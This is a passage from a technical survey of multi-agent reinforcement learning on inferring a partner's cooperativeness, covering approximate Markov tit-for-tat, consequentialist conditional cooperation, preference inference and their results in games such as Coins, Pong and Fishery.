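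A partner may also be following a different convention. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with more than one reasonable way to cooperate. In one, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. B has the larger total and S is more equal, so two fair-minded players can insist on different options and both get nothing.

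The weight w describes such players badly. If the second player insists on S because it is equal, its choice fits any w below 1/2, which makes it look rather selfish. If the first player insists on S for the same reason, it gives up 2 points so that the other can gain 1, which fits only a w above 2 and makes it look extraordinarily generous. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) finds that describing people's choices also takes more than one number. A model with seven parameters, including separate ones for altruism, envy and guilt, explained them far better than the usual simpler models, even after a penalty for its complexity. The paper also finds that antisocial preferences are more common than earlier estimates suggested.

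Misreading a partner's convention can lead to conflict. In a more complex game, Stastny and colleagues tested agents based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, which punishes departures from a cooperative policy. These agents mistook some attempts to divide rewards fairly for defection and punished them. Stastny and colleagues therefore had the agent first check whether its partner was following another acceptable principle and, if so, choose its own principle again from a list. In repeated play of the game with options B and S, the players then failed to coordinate only if their lists had no principle in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the principle it prefers, because an agent that accepts either one will end up following it.

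Punishment is even easier to mistake for malice. In both of McKee and colleagues' games, an agent can give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent. Taken alone, the shot is worthwhile only for an agent whose w is below −0.02. But the games include the beam because punishment might discourage free-riding, so an agent may fire it for that reason. Selfish agents also fired it often early in training, before they learned not to.

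The agent has to look at its own record as well as its partner's to recognise a punisher. It can also cooperate for a while and see whether the attacks stop, at the risk of further losses if they don't. Some models include reciprocity in the weight a player gives to another's reward. In Levine's model, this weight depends on how altruistic the player believes its opponent to be. Damer and Gini's agent sets its attitude slightly above its estimate of the opponent's, but never below 0, because revenge would lower its own reward.

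Even an altruistic agent can look selfish, because when every agent wants the others to have the reward, some still have to collect it. When McKee and colleagues gave every agent in a population an altruistic target of 90°, a few agents collected most of the reward while the others supported them.

### A malicious partner that cooperates for a time

The opposite mistake is to trust a partner because it has behaved well so far. Suppose the agent breaks off contact after the first Take or Wreck, but after five rounds of sharing it trusts its partner with something ten times as valuable, so that the agent would lose 50 points from a Wreck instead of 5. For a partner with w = −1 and γ = 0.9, wrecking at once is worth 6. Five rounds of sharing are worth nothing to this partner, but the Wreck that follows is worth 51, or about 30 after discounting, so it shares five times and then wrecks.

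A cooperative partner would also have shared five times, and so would a patient selfish one that wanted the agent to keep dealing with it, so those rounds give the agent no reason to prefer one explanation over another. Good behaviour is better evidence of cooperation when the partner could have gained immediately by behaving badly and had no larger opportunity to wait for.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

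Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this is impossible without some assumption about how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Any observed policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

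A partner that always shares may have w = 1 and choose the best option by its own standards, or it may have w = −1 and always choose the worst one, since sharing is worth only 0 to such a partner. Likewise, a partner that always wrecks may be malicious and competent, or cooperative and wrong every time. More observation doesn't help, because both explanations fit even when the observer knows the partner's whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

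Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so an explanation that gives an agent the exact opposite goals is about as simple as the original. Other odd explanations, such as that the agent has no goals and just happens to act as it does, are among the simplest. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be more complex than these.

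People constantly judge each other's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let a program infer the rest. The problem is often smaller in games between learning agents. If the agent already knows what earns its partner points, only w and the partner's skill remain unknown, and distinguishing three types may be enough. The agent can then compare how well each type explains what the partner did. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, models in a similar way how people recognise that one character is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill.

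If the agent doesn't know what its partner finds rewarding apart from others' rewards, it needs to observe the partner in more than one situation. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing experts in different environments determines their shared reward function up to a constant. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply the idea to agents that place an unknown weight on others' rewards, varying their companions instead of their environments.

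A cook who always brings ingredients to a colleague who loves making soup may enjoy fetching ingredients or may want to please the colleague. Pairing the cook with someone who is indifferent to soup helps to separate the two motives. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups that differ enough in how the other members respond to the situation, an observer can recover the weights exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. They assume that the agents make noisy but sensible choices and have settled into an equilibrium, so their proof doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

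In tests on randomly generated three-player games, Villin and Dimitrakakis scaled the error in the estimated weights so that random guessing scored 1. Their main method, which assumes only that play is close to optimal, had an error of 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Another method assumed exactly the kind of noisy choice that the simulated agents made, and its error rose only from 0.040 to 0.059. An accurate assumption about rationality can apparently make up for much of the missing variety, although this method was less reliable in four-player games.

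They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs and used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with an adjustable weight. With data from all three pairings, the partner was about as helpful as one given the chefs' true rewards. A rival method used data from only one pairing. Raising the weight of the partner built from that method's estimates did not help the chef working with it, and in some cases made the chef do worse.

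*MA-UITD* (2026) infers each agent's rewards from recordings alone, while allowing for how the agents anticipate one another. But an agent that meets a stranger has no such recordings, and usually can't watch the stranger with other companions. It can instead change its own policy and see how the stranger responds, which Villin and Dimitrakakis describe as a similar source of information. If the change involves defecting, it carries the same risk as testing the unforgiving partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

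## Judging a partner by the expected gain from its actions

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017, revised 2018), extends tit-for-tat to games in which no single move counts as cooperation. At each step, the agent estimates how much expected reward its partner has gained by not acting as a cooperative partner would. When the total gain exceeds a set threshold, the agent defects for long enough to outweigh it, then returns to cooperation.

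### Why the switching rule is written by hand

An amTFT agent learns how to cooperate and how to defect, but its designers write the rule for switching between them. They do this because ordinary self-play tends to settle into constant defection, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's test, the two agents could have learned tit-for-tat, and every game began as if both had just cooperated. Even so, they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs no longer posed a dilemma.

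Reciprocating benefits an agent only if its partner already reciprocates. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the exact condition for a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Let r be the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates, minus that probability after the agent defects. One more act of cooperation then loses the agent c and gains it an expected b × r, so it is worthwhile only if r is above c/b. A partner that starts out playing at random has an r of about 0, so a selfish learner paired with it learns to defect.

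Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that Q-learners can leave constant defection if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Both players in their proof use the same table of Q values. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and γ = 0.9, endless mutual defection is worth 10. Suppose the initial estimates after mutual defection are 15 for cooperating and slightly more for defecting. As the players defect, their estimate for defecting falls towards 10, and once it drops below 15 they try cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation also starts between about 19.5 and 30, they then learn a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise.

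In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, 2,500 selfish learners all adjusted their policies at once. With equal learning speeds, the population ended in constant defection, but with widely varying speeds it settled near generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Cooperation survived because the slow learners were still reciprocating when the population had stopped forgiving. Training against diverse partners can also lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) achieved this using standard reinforcement learning and agents with memory.

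Self-play can avoid defection, but whether it does depends on how the learners start, how fast they learn and whom they train with. Someone who designs one agent to meet a stranger controls only some of these factors. A hand-written rule at least makes that agent's own responses predictable.

### The debit

Before play begins, the agent needs two policies for each player. Self-play on the sum of both rewards produces the cooperative policy, πC. Ordinary self-play, in which each player receives only its own reward, produces the defecting policy, πD. There is no other training, so amTFT can use whatever learning method already works for zero-sum games in the same environment.

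1. It starts by playing πC.
2. After each step, it works out what πC would have done in the partner's position and calculates the debit for what the partner actually did.
3. It adds the debit to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, it plays πD for k steps. The larger the total, the larger k is.
5. It then clears the total and returns to πC.

The debit for a step in state s is

debit = Q(s, action taken) − Q(s, cooperative action)

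where Q is the partner's expected reward if both players follow πC from the next step on. In the prisoner's dilemma, both terms contain the same future, so the debit for defecting against a cooperator is 4 − 3 = 1.

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the game Coins to test the method. A partner that takes a coin of the agent's colour gains 1 point, which adds a debit of roughly 1. The steps towards that coin don't count as gains, because Q is calculated on the assumption that the partner will turn back and cooperate. Their debits may even be slightly negative, since the detour delays the partner's next coin of its own colour. Apart from discounting and chance, the debits for the whole detour add up to what the partner gained by making it, which is a good reason to keep a total rather than judge each step separately.

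An agent that punished every action that differs from πC would often punish cooperators. If a coin lies two squares up and two squares to the right, there are six equally short routes to it, and cooperators from separate training runs may prefer different ones. These routes are worth the same, so the debit is zero. Judging by value also separates a trivial slip from the theft of a coin, which lets the agent match the punishment to the offence. The debit is negative for a partner that only hurts itself, so Yasir and colleagues' stag hunters, which settled for plants because they had never learned to hunt together, would not provoke punishment.

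The debit measures what the partner gains but not what the agent loses, so a malicious partner that gives up its own reward to harm the agent incurs no debit.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adapts amTFT's running tally to count the partner's effect on the agent's own expected reward. Its agents, called Reciprocators, subtract their own effect on the partner, so either side can bring the tally back to zero. During training, they receive extra reward for answering help with help and harm with harm. Reciprocators compare each of the partner's actions with its usual behaviour, so nobody has to supply a cooperative policy in advance. The drawback is that a completely predictable partner's actions no longer count towards the tally, even if it always defects.

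### Estimating the debit by simulation

A neural network can learn Q, but the debit is a small difference between two large Q values. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the partner's Q values are 31 for defecting and 30 for cooperating, so an error of 3 or 4 per cent in either can make defection look like cooperation, or the reverse. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge in their 2017 follow-up, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, that a suitable Q function can be hard to train.

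The agent can instead simulate what might have happened, using rollouts. It makes many copies of the game in its current state. In half of them the partner takes the action it really took, and in the other half it takes the cooperative action. Both players then follow πC in every copy. The agent averages the partner's rewards in each half, and the difference between the two averages is the estimated debit. If an action can only affect rewards for a limited number of steps, the simulations can stop after that many steps.

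Rollouts take a lot of computation. With 32 copies in each half and 50 steps per copy, the agent has to simulate 3,200 steps for every step it plays. The agent also needs a simulator of the game that it can run during play.

The estimates are also noisy. Suppose the partner's reward varies between copies with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 32 copies in each half, the error in a single debit has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the total after 100 steps is typically off by about 5 points, even if the partner has done nothing wrong. When Stastny and colleagues used amTFT, long rollouts made the debit so variable that their agents detected defections that had not happened. They switched to comparing only the immediate rewards of the two actions, which removes most of the noise but would miss a selfish action whose benefit comes several steps later.

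The threshold allows for such errors. A high threshold reduces false alarms but lets a selfish partner defect more before it is punished. If the threshold is 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can defect twice, reach a total of 2 and then cooperate for the rest of the game without being punished. A low threshold prevents this, but random errors will eventually push a cooperative partner over it.

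### How long to punish

The agent chooses the smallest k for which

(partner's value if both cooperate) − (partner's value if both defect for k steps and then cooperate) > α × debit

The multiplier α, which is greater than 1, sets how far the punishment must exceed the gain. If the partner has built up several debits, their total replaces the single debit.

With the same payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and no discounting, the partner gains 1 by defecting once. Each step of punishment gives it 1 instead of 3, so it loses 2. If α = 1.5, one step is enough because 2 is greater than 1.5. If α = 2, the loss from one step only equals α, and the inequality is strict, so k = 2.

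Discounting weakens punishment slightly because punishment starts one step after the offence. α must be at least 1/γ, or about 1.11 when γ = 0.9, to be sure that the punishment outweighs the gain. A single step of punishment deters the partner if 2γ > 1, which means γ must be above 1/2. Bertrand and colleagues' condition for Pavlov to sustain cooperation with these payoffs is the same, because Pavlov also answers a defection with one step of mutual defection. If the agent can punish indefinitely, it can deter any partner with γ above 1/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

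A partner that always defects exploits the agent again each time the agent resumes cooperating. With k = 1, the players alternate between a step where the agent gets 0 and the partner 4, and a step where both get 1. The agent averages 0.5 and the partner 2.5. With k = 2, the averages are 0.67 and 2. The partner would earn 3 per step by cooperating, but if it never learns this, the agent keeps earning less than the 1 point per step it could get by always defecting. The agent clears its total after each punishment, so it treats the tenth offence like the first. Longer punishments for repeat offenders would reduce the agent's loss but make each false alarm more harmful.

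### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if an agent commits to amTFT, its partner's best reply is to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. During a punishment phase, the best reply is to defect until the phase ends and then cooperate. The theorem applies to an idealised agent that knows πC, πD and all the values exactly, so it needs no threshold and punishes any positive debit. The theorem also assumes that from every state there is a punishment long enough to outweigh the gain from defecting.

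The proof uses the standard fact that, in a discounted game, a policy is a best reply if the player cannot gain by departing from it once and then returning to it immediately. When the agent is cooperating, a partner that departs from its policy gains the debit but then loses more than that in punishment. When the agent is punishing, the partner cannot, by assumption, do better than πD, and it cannot shorten the punishment phase.

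The assumption that πD is the best reply to πD during a punishment holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better move, but fails in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), a player facing a defector gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. An amTFT agent would calculate that its partner loses 3 points per step of punishment, but a partner that cooperates loses only 2. That is still more than the 1 point the partner gained by defecting, but by a smaller margin than the agent calculated. In a larger game, where πD comes from imperfect training, a partner may find a much better reply and make the punishment too weak.

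The theorem also assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable. If two pairs of policies both achieve the highest total reward, then a player from one pair and a player from the other must also achieve it together. This holds in Coins if every cooperator collects its own colour, but it fails for two people walking towards each other in a corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they will bump into each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that such a game adds a coordination problem to the problem of cooperation. Because an amTFT agent judges its partner against a single πC, it may treat a cooperative partner that follows the other convention as a defector.

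The theorem assumes that the agent is committed to amTFT and covers only how the partner should respond. If the partner always cooperates, a purely selfish agent would do better to exploit it than to keep playing amTFT.

### Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich measure a policy X by three numbers. In the definitions below, C is the cooperative policy and D the defecting one.

- SelfMatch is what X earns when it plays against itself.
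- Safety is what X earns against D, minus what D earns against D. It is negative if a defector can exploit X.
- IncentC is what a partner earns by playing C against X, minus what it earns by playing D against X. It is positive if X makes cooperation worthwhile.

They also tested Grim, which cooperates until it detects a defection and then defects forever. The results in Coins were as follows.

| Policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
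|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Pure cooperators do best with each other, but a defector gains 41 points by exploiting them. With amTFT, a partner earns 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. Two amTFT agents score slightly lower together than two pure cooperators, probably because they occasionally mistake cooperation for defection. The Safety score of −16 for amTFT fits an agent that keeps returning to cooperation and being exploited again.

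Grim would be an excellent deterrent if it never made a mistake, but two Grim agents earned almost nothing together. Its IncentC score suggests why. Cooperating with Grim, instead of defecting against it, lowered a player's score by 59. Doing the same with a constant defector lowers it by 58, as measured by Safety for pure cooperation. Grim must therefore have behaved like a constant defector for nearly the whole game, even towards cooperators. Independently trained policies never match perfectly, so Grim soon sees something it takes for a defection and then defects for the rest of the game.

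The other test was the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the Atari video game Pong in which the player that scores gains 1 point and its partner loses 2. The players do best jointly if nobody scores. Cooperators learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, while selfish players tried to win every point. For their follow-up, Peysakhovich and Lerer reused 18 pairs of agents trained in the original work and obtained these results.

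| Policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Constant defection | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The results follow the same pattern as in Coins but are weaker. Two amTFT agents miss out on about a quarter of the possible gains from cooperation, and amTFT gives a partner only a small incentive to cooperate.

In a riskier version, a player that concedes a point loses 20 points one time in ten and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2. Over games of 1,000 steps, amTFT remained hard to exploit (Safety −3.1) and still rewarded cooperation (IncentC 2.5), because it judges an action by its expected consequences without waiting for a rare, heavy loss. An agent that judged its partner only by the rewards it had received did much worse on both measures. However, two amTFT agents averaged −3.6 each, compared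 with −0.7 for two pure cooperators and −5.8 for two defectors, so they lost more than half the benefit of cooperating.

### Teaching a selfish learner

The partners in these tests had finished learning. In a further experiment in Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a fixed amTFT agent with a learner that trained only on its own reward, and the learner came to cooperate. Two selfish learners training together in the same game learn to grab every coin, so the change came from the amTFT agent's behaviour.

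The experiment did not carry over to the Pong Player's Dilemma. The theorem shows that cooperation is the best reply to amTFT, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. In Pong, many steps pass between hitting the ball and scoring, and the punishment comes later still. A learner may struggle to connect the punishment with the shot that caused it, especially when the incentive is as small as the 2.6 points above.

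Success in Coins is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) examined a version in which a new coin appears as soon as a player takes one. They found that an agent without memory could influence a learner about as well as one with memory, because the board often shows what has just happened. For instance, if both players and a coin are on the same square, almost certainly both went for the same coin, and it was the wrong colour for one of them. In many other games, what happened is no longer visible, so only an agent with memory can respond to it.

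Khan and colleagues also found that a skilled agent could take all the coins before a beginner reached them, which prevented the beginner from learning anything. A learner that rarely takes the teacher's coins may therefore be unable to reach them rather than cooperative. To tell the difference, researchers need to check how many coins the learner collects in total. Zhou and colleagues checked this for their Reciprocators. A selfish learner trained with a Reciprocator took more coins of its own colour and fewer of the other colour, while both agents kept collecting coins at close to the maximum rate. Unlike the amTFT teacher, the Reciprocator was still learning.

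### What the agent has to know

To calculate a debit, an amTFT agent must see the state of the game and the partner's action, and know what the partner finds rewarding. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider the method complex or even impossible to apply when the agent sees only part of the game. For example, if a partner fishes on the far side of a lake, out of the agent's sight, the agent can't compare what the partner did with what it should have done.

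Knowing the partner's rewards may be an even stronger requirement. Stastny and colleagues observe that separate companies might train their agents on different models of the world and have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. A wrong guess would affect every part of amTFT, because πC, the debit and the punishment length all depend on the rewards.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement by having the agent estimate the partner's values from its own. The agent learns a Q function from its own rewards and trains a model to predict the partner's response to each of its actions. It estimates what an outcome is worth to the partner by swapping the two actions and looking up its own Q value for the swapped pair. Its cooperative policy maximises its own value plus a multiple of this estimate.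 Its defecting policy subtracts the estimate, so it tries to hurt the partner, whereas πD in amTFT is merely selfish.

The agent learns both policies during play and switches between them with a simplified form of the amTFT rule. Morri and colleagues tested it on three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and on a small version of Cleanup. A single agent using the method, whether already trained or still learning alongside its partners, could induce cooperation in standard learners that otherwise ended up defecting. The swap makes sense only if both players have the same actions, the game works the same way for each, and their payoffs come in the same order, though the sizes may differ. The agent also still has to see the full state and the partner's actions.

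### When the highest total is not the obvious aim

All of amTFT's judgements depend on defining cooperation as the policy with the highest total reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider this a natural choice in symmetric games but note that people also care about inequality and social norms.

In Demir and colleagues' unequal version of Coins, the total reward rises by 0.5 whether the low earner picks up a coin of its own colour or the high earner takes that coin. In the second case, the high earner gains 1.5 and the low earner loses 1. Training on the total gives the high earner no reason to leave the coin alone, except when the low earner could reach it sooner. So whether an amTFT agent in the low earner's position would treat the loss as theft depends on which behaviour its πC happened to learn in training.

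Stastny and colleagues measured how much agents lose when they disagree about the aim. In their modified Coins, the players get the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one player benefits more from these coins. A fairer arrangement lets the player that benefits less take some coins alone. On a scale where 1 is the best result under either aim and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate, two amTFT agents that both pursued the highest total scored 0.82. When the first player pursued the highest total and the second a more equal split, they scored 0.12. With the aims swapped, they scored 0.92, presumably because neither player then took more than the other was willing to give. Each agent was cooperating by its own definition in all three cases. In the case that failed, much of the loss came from the punishment that is supposed to protect cooperation.

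## Judging a partner by the rewards one receives

An agent can calculate a debit only if it sees what its partner does. When it can't, it may still learn something about its partner from its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer used this idea in a method called consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), in which the agent cooperates while its average reward is high enough and defects otherwise. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which agents see each other's actions but not each other's rewards, so each agent estimates the others' rewards with a model of its own.

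### The threshold

CCC uses the same cooperative and defecting policies as amTFT, πC and πD. Let ρCC be the agent's average reward per step when both players follow πC for a long time, and ρCD its average when it follows πC and the partner follows πD. The agent plays πC as long as its average reward so far is above

T = (1 − α) × ρCC + α × ρCD

and plays πD otherwise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. It has nothing to do with the α that sets the length of punishment in amTFT. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, ρCC is 3 and ρCD is 0, so α = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.

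Punishment lasts until the agent's average is above T again, and the agent then returns to πC. A partner can shorten the punishment by being generous, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner does this by cooperating while the agent defects, which gives the agent 4 points and the partner none.

### What holds in the long run

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees. If the partner always follows πC, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior keeps the agent's long-run average reward below T, the partner's own average can't exceed what it would get from mutual defection. In the example, a constant cooperator ends up with 3 points per step and a constant defector with 1.

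The proof for cooperators starts from the fact that an agent facing a constant cooperator earns at least ρCC on average, even if it defects some of the time. Its average must therefore eventually rise above T. Its total reward then exceeds the total needed to meet the threshold by a growing margin, until no plausible run of low rewards could bring the average back below T and the agent almost certainly cooperates for good. The proof for defectors relies on the assumption that πD is a best response to itself. An agent whose average settles below T plays πD from then on, so the partner can do no better than mutual defection.

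Both proofs assume reward ergodicity, which means that for any pair of policies, the long-run average rewards are the same whatever state the game starts in. This rules out games where players can do permanent damage. In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, for example, a patch picked bare never recovers. Once the whole map is bare, even a perfect cooperator can't raise a CCC agent's average reward, so the agent would go on punishing the cooperator.

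The agent must also lose nothing by mixing its two policies against a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room where cooperating means walking to the left side and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and gets nothing. To prevent this, they use two thresholds, a lower one for stopping cooperation and a higher one for resuming it. With α = 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the agent in the example would stop cooperating at 2.4 and resume above 2.7.

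### Goodwill and grudges

The guarantees don't cover how soon the agent reacts. Because it judges its partner by an average, a partner that has cooperated for longer can also exploit it for longer before it responds. Suppose both players cooperate for 40 steps, which gives the agent 120 points, and the partner then starts to defect. The agent gets nothing more, but its average takes ten defections to fall to the threshold of 2.4 points per step (120 points over 50 steps). By then the partner has gained 10 points. After 400 cooperative steps, the partner could defect 100 times before the average fell that far.

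A bad record also takes a long time to undo. If the partner defects for the first 100 steps, the agent collects 99 points, because it cooperates once and then defects. To bring the agent's average back above 2.4, the partner must then cooperate for 89 steps while the agent defects, earning nothing in that time. An amTFT agent would have cleared the debt after each punishment. Two CCC agents can get stuck in mutual defection. If both averages fall below 2.4, both agents defect and get 1 point per step, so neither average can recover. The guarantee for cooperators doesn't rule this out, because it covers only partners that always follow πC, and a CCC agent sometimes switches to defecting.

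A partner can exploit this leniency without triggering punishment. If it defects in slightly fewer than one step in five, the agent's average stays just above 2.4 and the partner earns almost 3.2 per step, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. The guarantee against defection doesn't apply, since the agent's average never falls below T. A smaller α would reduce what the partner could gain this way, but would also make the agent quicker to punish a cooperator after some bad luck.

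Morri and colleagues use a rule that prevents a partner from building up credit by cooperating. Their agent adds up how much less each of the partner's actions is worth to it than a cooperative action would have been, and never lets the sum go below zero. If it counts only immediate rewards, each defection in the prisoner's dilemma adds 3. With a limit of 5, the agent tolerates one defection and punishes the second, however many times the partner has cooperated before. This rule requires the agent to see the partner's actions, but the agent could apply the same floor to rewards by adding up 2.4 minus the reward from each step. A defection would then add 2.4 and a cooperative step would subtract 0.6, so the agent would respond to the third defection in a row, however good the earlier record. However, in a game with random rewards, the agent would more often mistake a short run of bad luck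 for defection.

Another objection is that the agent chooses between only two policies. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that partners can cooperate to some degree, and that neither full cooperation nor full defection may be the right response to a partner that cooperates partially. If a partner manages to cooperate in only two steps out of three, an agent that always cooperated with it would average 2 points, twice the reward for mutual defection. The agent defects anyway, because 2 is below the threshold. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* proposes roughly matching the partner's degree of cooperation instead.

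### A threshold for games that end

Real games are finite, and an agent can do badly for a while through no fault of its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer list three causes: the partner may have learned a slightly different πC, the starting position may be poor, and the rewards may be random. They allow for all three by simulating many complete games before or during play. In half of them both players follow πC, and in the other half a player following πC faces one following πD. The threshold for the agent's total reward after t steps is

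T(t) = (1 − α) × (a low percentile of the totals in the cooperative games) + α × (the average total in the exploited games)

With the example values of the 10th percentile and α = 0.05, slightly fewer than one cooperative game in ten should fall below the threshold at any given step by chance alone. Raising the percentile or lowering α detects defectors sooner but also wrongly flags more cooperators.

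The method needs little computation. In the tournaments, the agent ran 32 simulated games of each kind alongside the real one and advanced each by one step for every real step. That made 64 simulated steps per real step, compared with 3,200 for the amTFT rollouts in the earlier example. A designer can also calculate the thresholds once, before the agent meets any partners.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed the game Fishery so that each agent's actions are hidden from its partner. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each on a five-by-five grid, and neither sees the other's side. Young fish appear at random on both sides and mature as they swim to the other. An agent catches a fish by walking over it, and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. An agent that catches a young fish therefore gains 1 point but may deprive its partner of 3. If both agents leave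 the young fish alone, each fish they catch is worth 3 points instead of 1.

The agent never sees its partner take a young fish, only that fewer mature fish arrive, which could also be chance. To test whether the reward total is a good enough sign, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents on their own rewards and on the sum of both. The selfish agents tried to catch everything and did poorly, while those trained on the sum learned to let young fish go. In simulated games, the totals of exploited agents mostly soon fell below the threshold, while those of agents with cooperative partners mostly stayed above it.

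They then matched CCC agents with agents that always cooperated and agents that always defected, and ran a tournament of 1,000-step games between agents that had not trained together. The CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly limited what defectors could take. They also did well with each other, so the deadlock described above can't have been common. A partner earned more by cooperating with them than by defecting. The results were similar in Coins, played on a larger board than before, although there the agents could see everything.

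Hidden actions also make it harder to learn πC. In Fishery, learning methods that estimate the value of each state failed to find cooperative policies for agents without memory. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect this is because an agent sees the same empty water after eating a fish as after letting it swim across, although the second state is worth more to the pair. They instead used a method that adjusts the policy directly.

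Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a similar difficulty in a game with no conflict of interest. Two agents each have a door to open, but there is only one key. Each gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open, so the first to use the key should then drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never had it. Agents trained with any of the standard methods the researchers first tried earned the larger reward less often than agents that moved at random. One simple type of learner succeeded once it could observe its own last action, but the more specialised multi-agent methods still failed. If πC comes from a training process that missed the cooperative solution, a threshold calculated from it will be too low and the agent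 will accept too little from its partner.

### Pong with rare losses

CCC also works in games where the agent sees everything, so Peysakhovich and Lerer compared it with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma. They used the same three measures as before, and higher is better on each.

| Game | Policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
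| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the agent immediately loses 2 points whenever its partner scores, so the agent's total reward accurately reflects how often the partner has defected. CCC did slightly better there than amTFT on all three measures and used much less computation.

In the risky version, where an agent that concedes a point loses 20 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, CCC became much easier to exploit, and a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. Judging by the scores for pure cooperation, a defector wins about 12 points in a game against a constant cooperator. The chance that none of those 12 points brings a loss is 0.9 to the power 12, or 28 per cent. In more than a quarter of such games, then, the agent would see no sign in its rewards that anything was wrong, and in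 many others the first sign would come late. Pure cooperation had a Safety score of −23.6 in the risky game, so CCC still prevented about half of the exploitation.

Two CCC agents cooperated in risky Pong and together lost far less than two amTFT agents, since an agent that rarely detects defection also rarely mistakes cooperation for it. In a long enough game, a CCC agent could identify a defector from its own average reward, as CCC's guarantees require, but 1,000 steps were too few.

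### Intention or outcome

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe amTFT as judging by intention and CCC as judging by consequences. Here intention means only the result that could be expected from an action when the partner chose it. An amTFT agent doesn't work out why the partner wanted that result.

A dice game from psychology illustrates the difference. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, ran a version with two dice. One player, the roller, chooses which die to roll, and the result determines how $4 is split. The fair die splits the money evenly two times in three and otherwise gives it all to the roller. The selfish die reverses these chances. The other player sees both the choice of die and the result.

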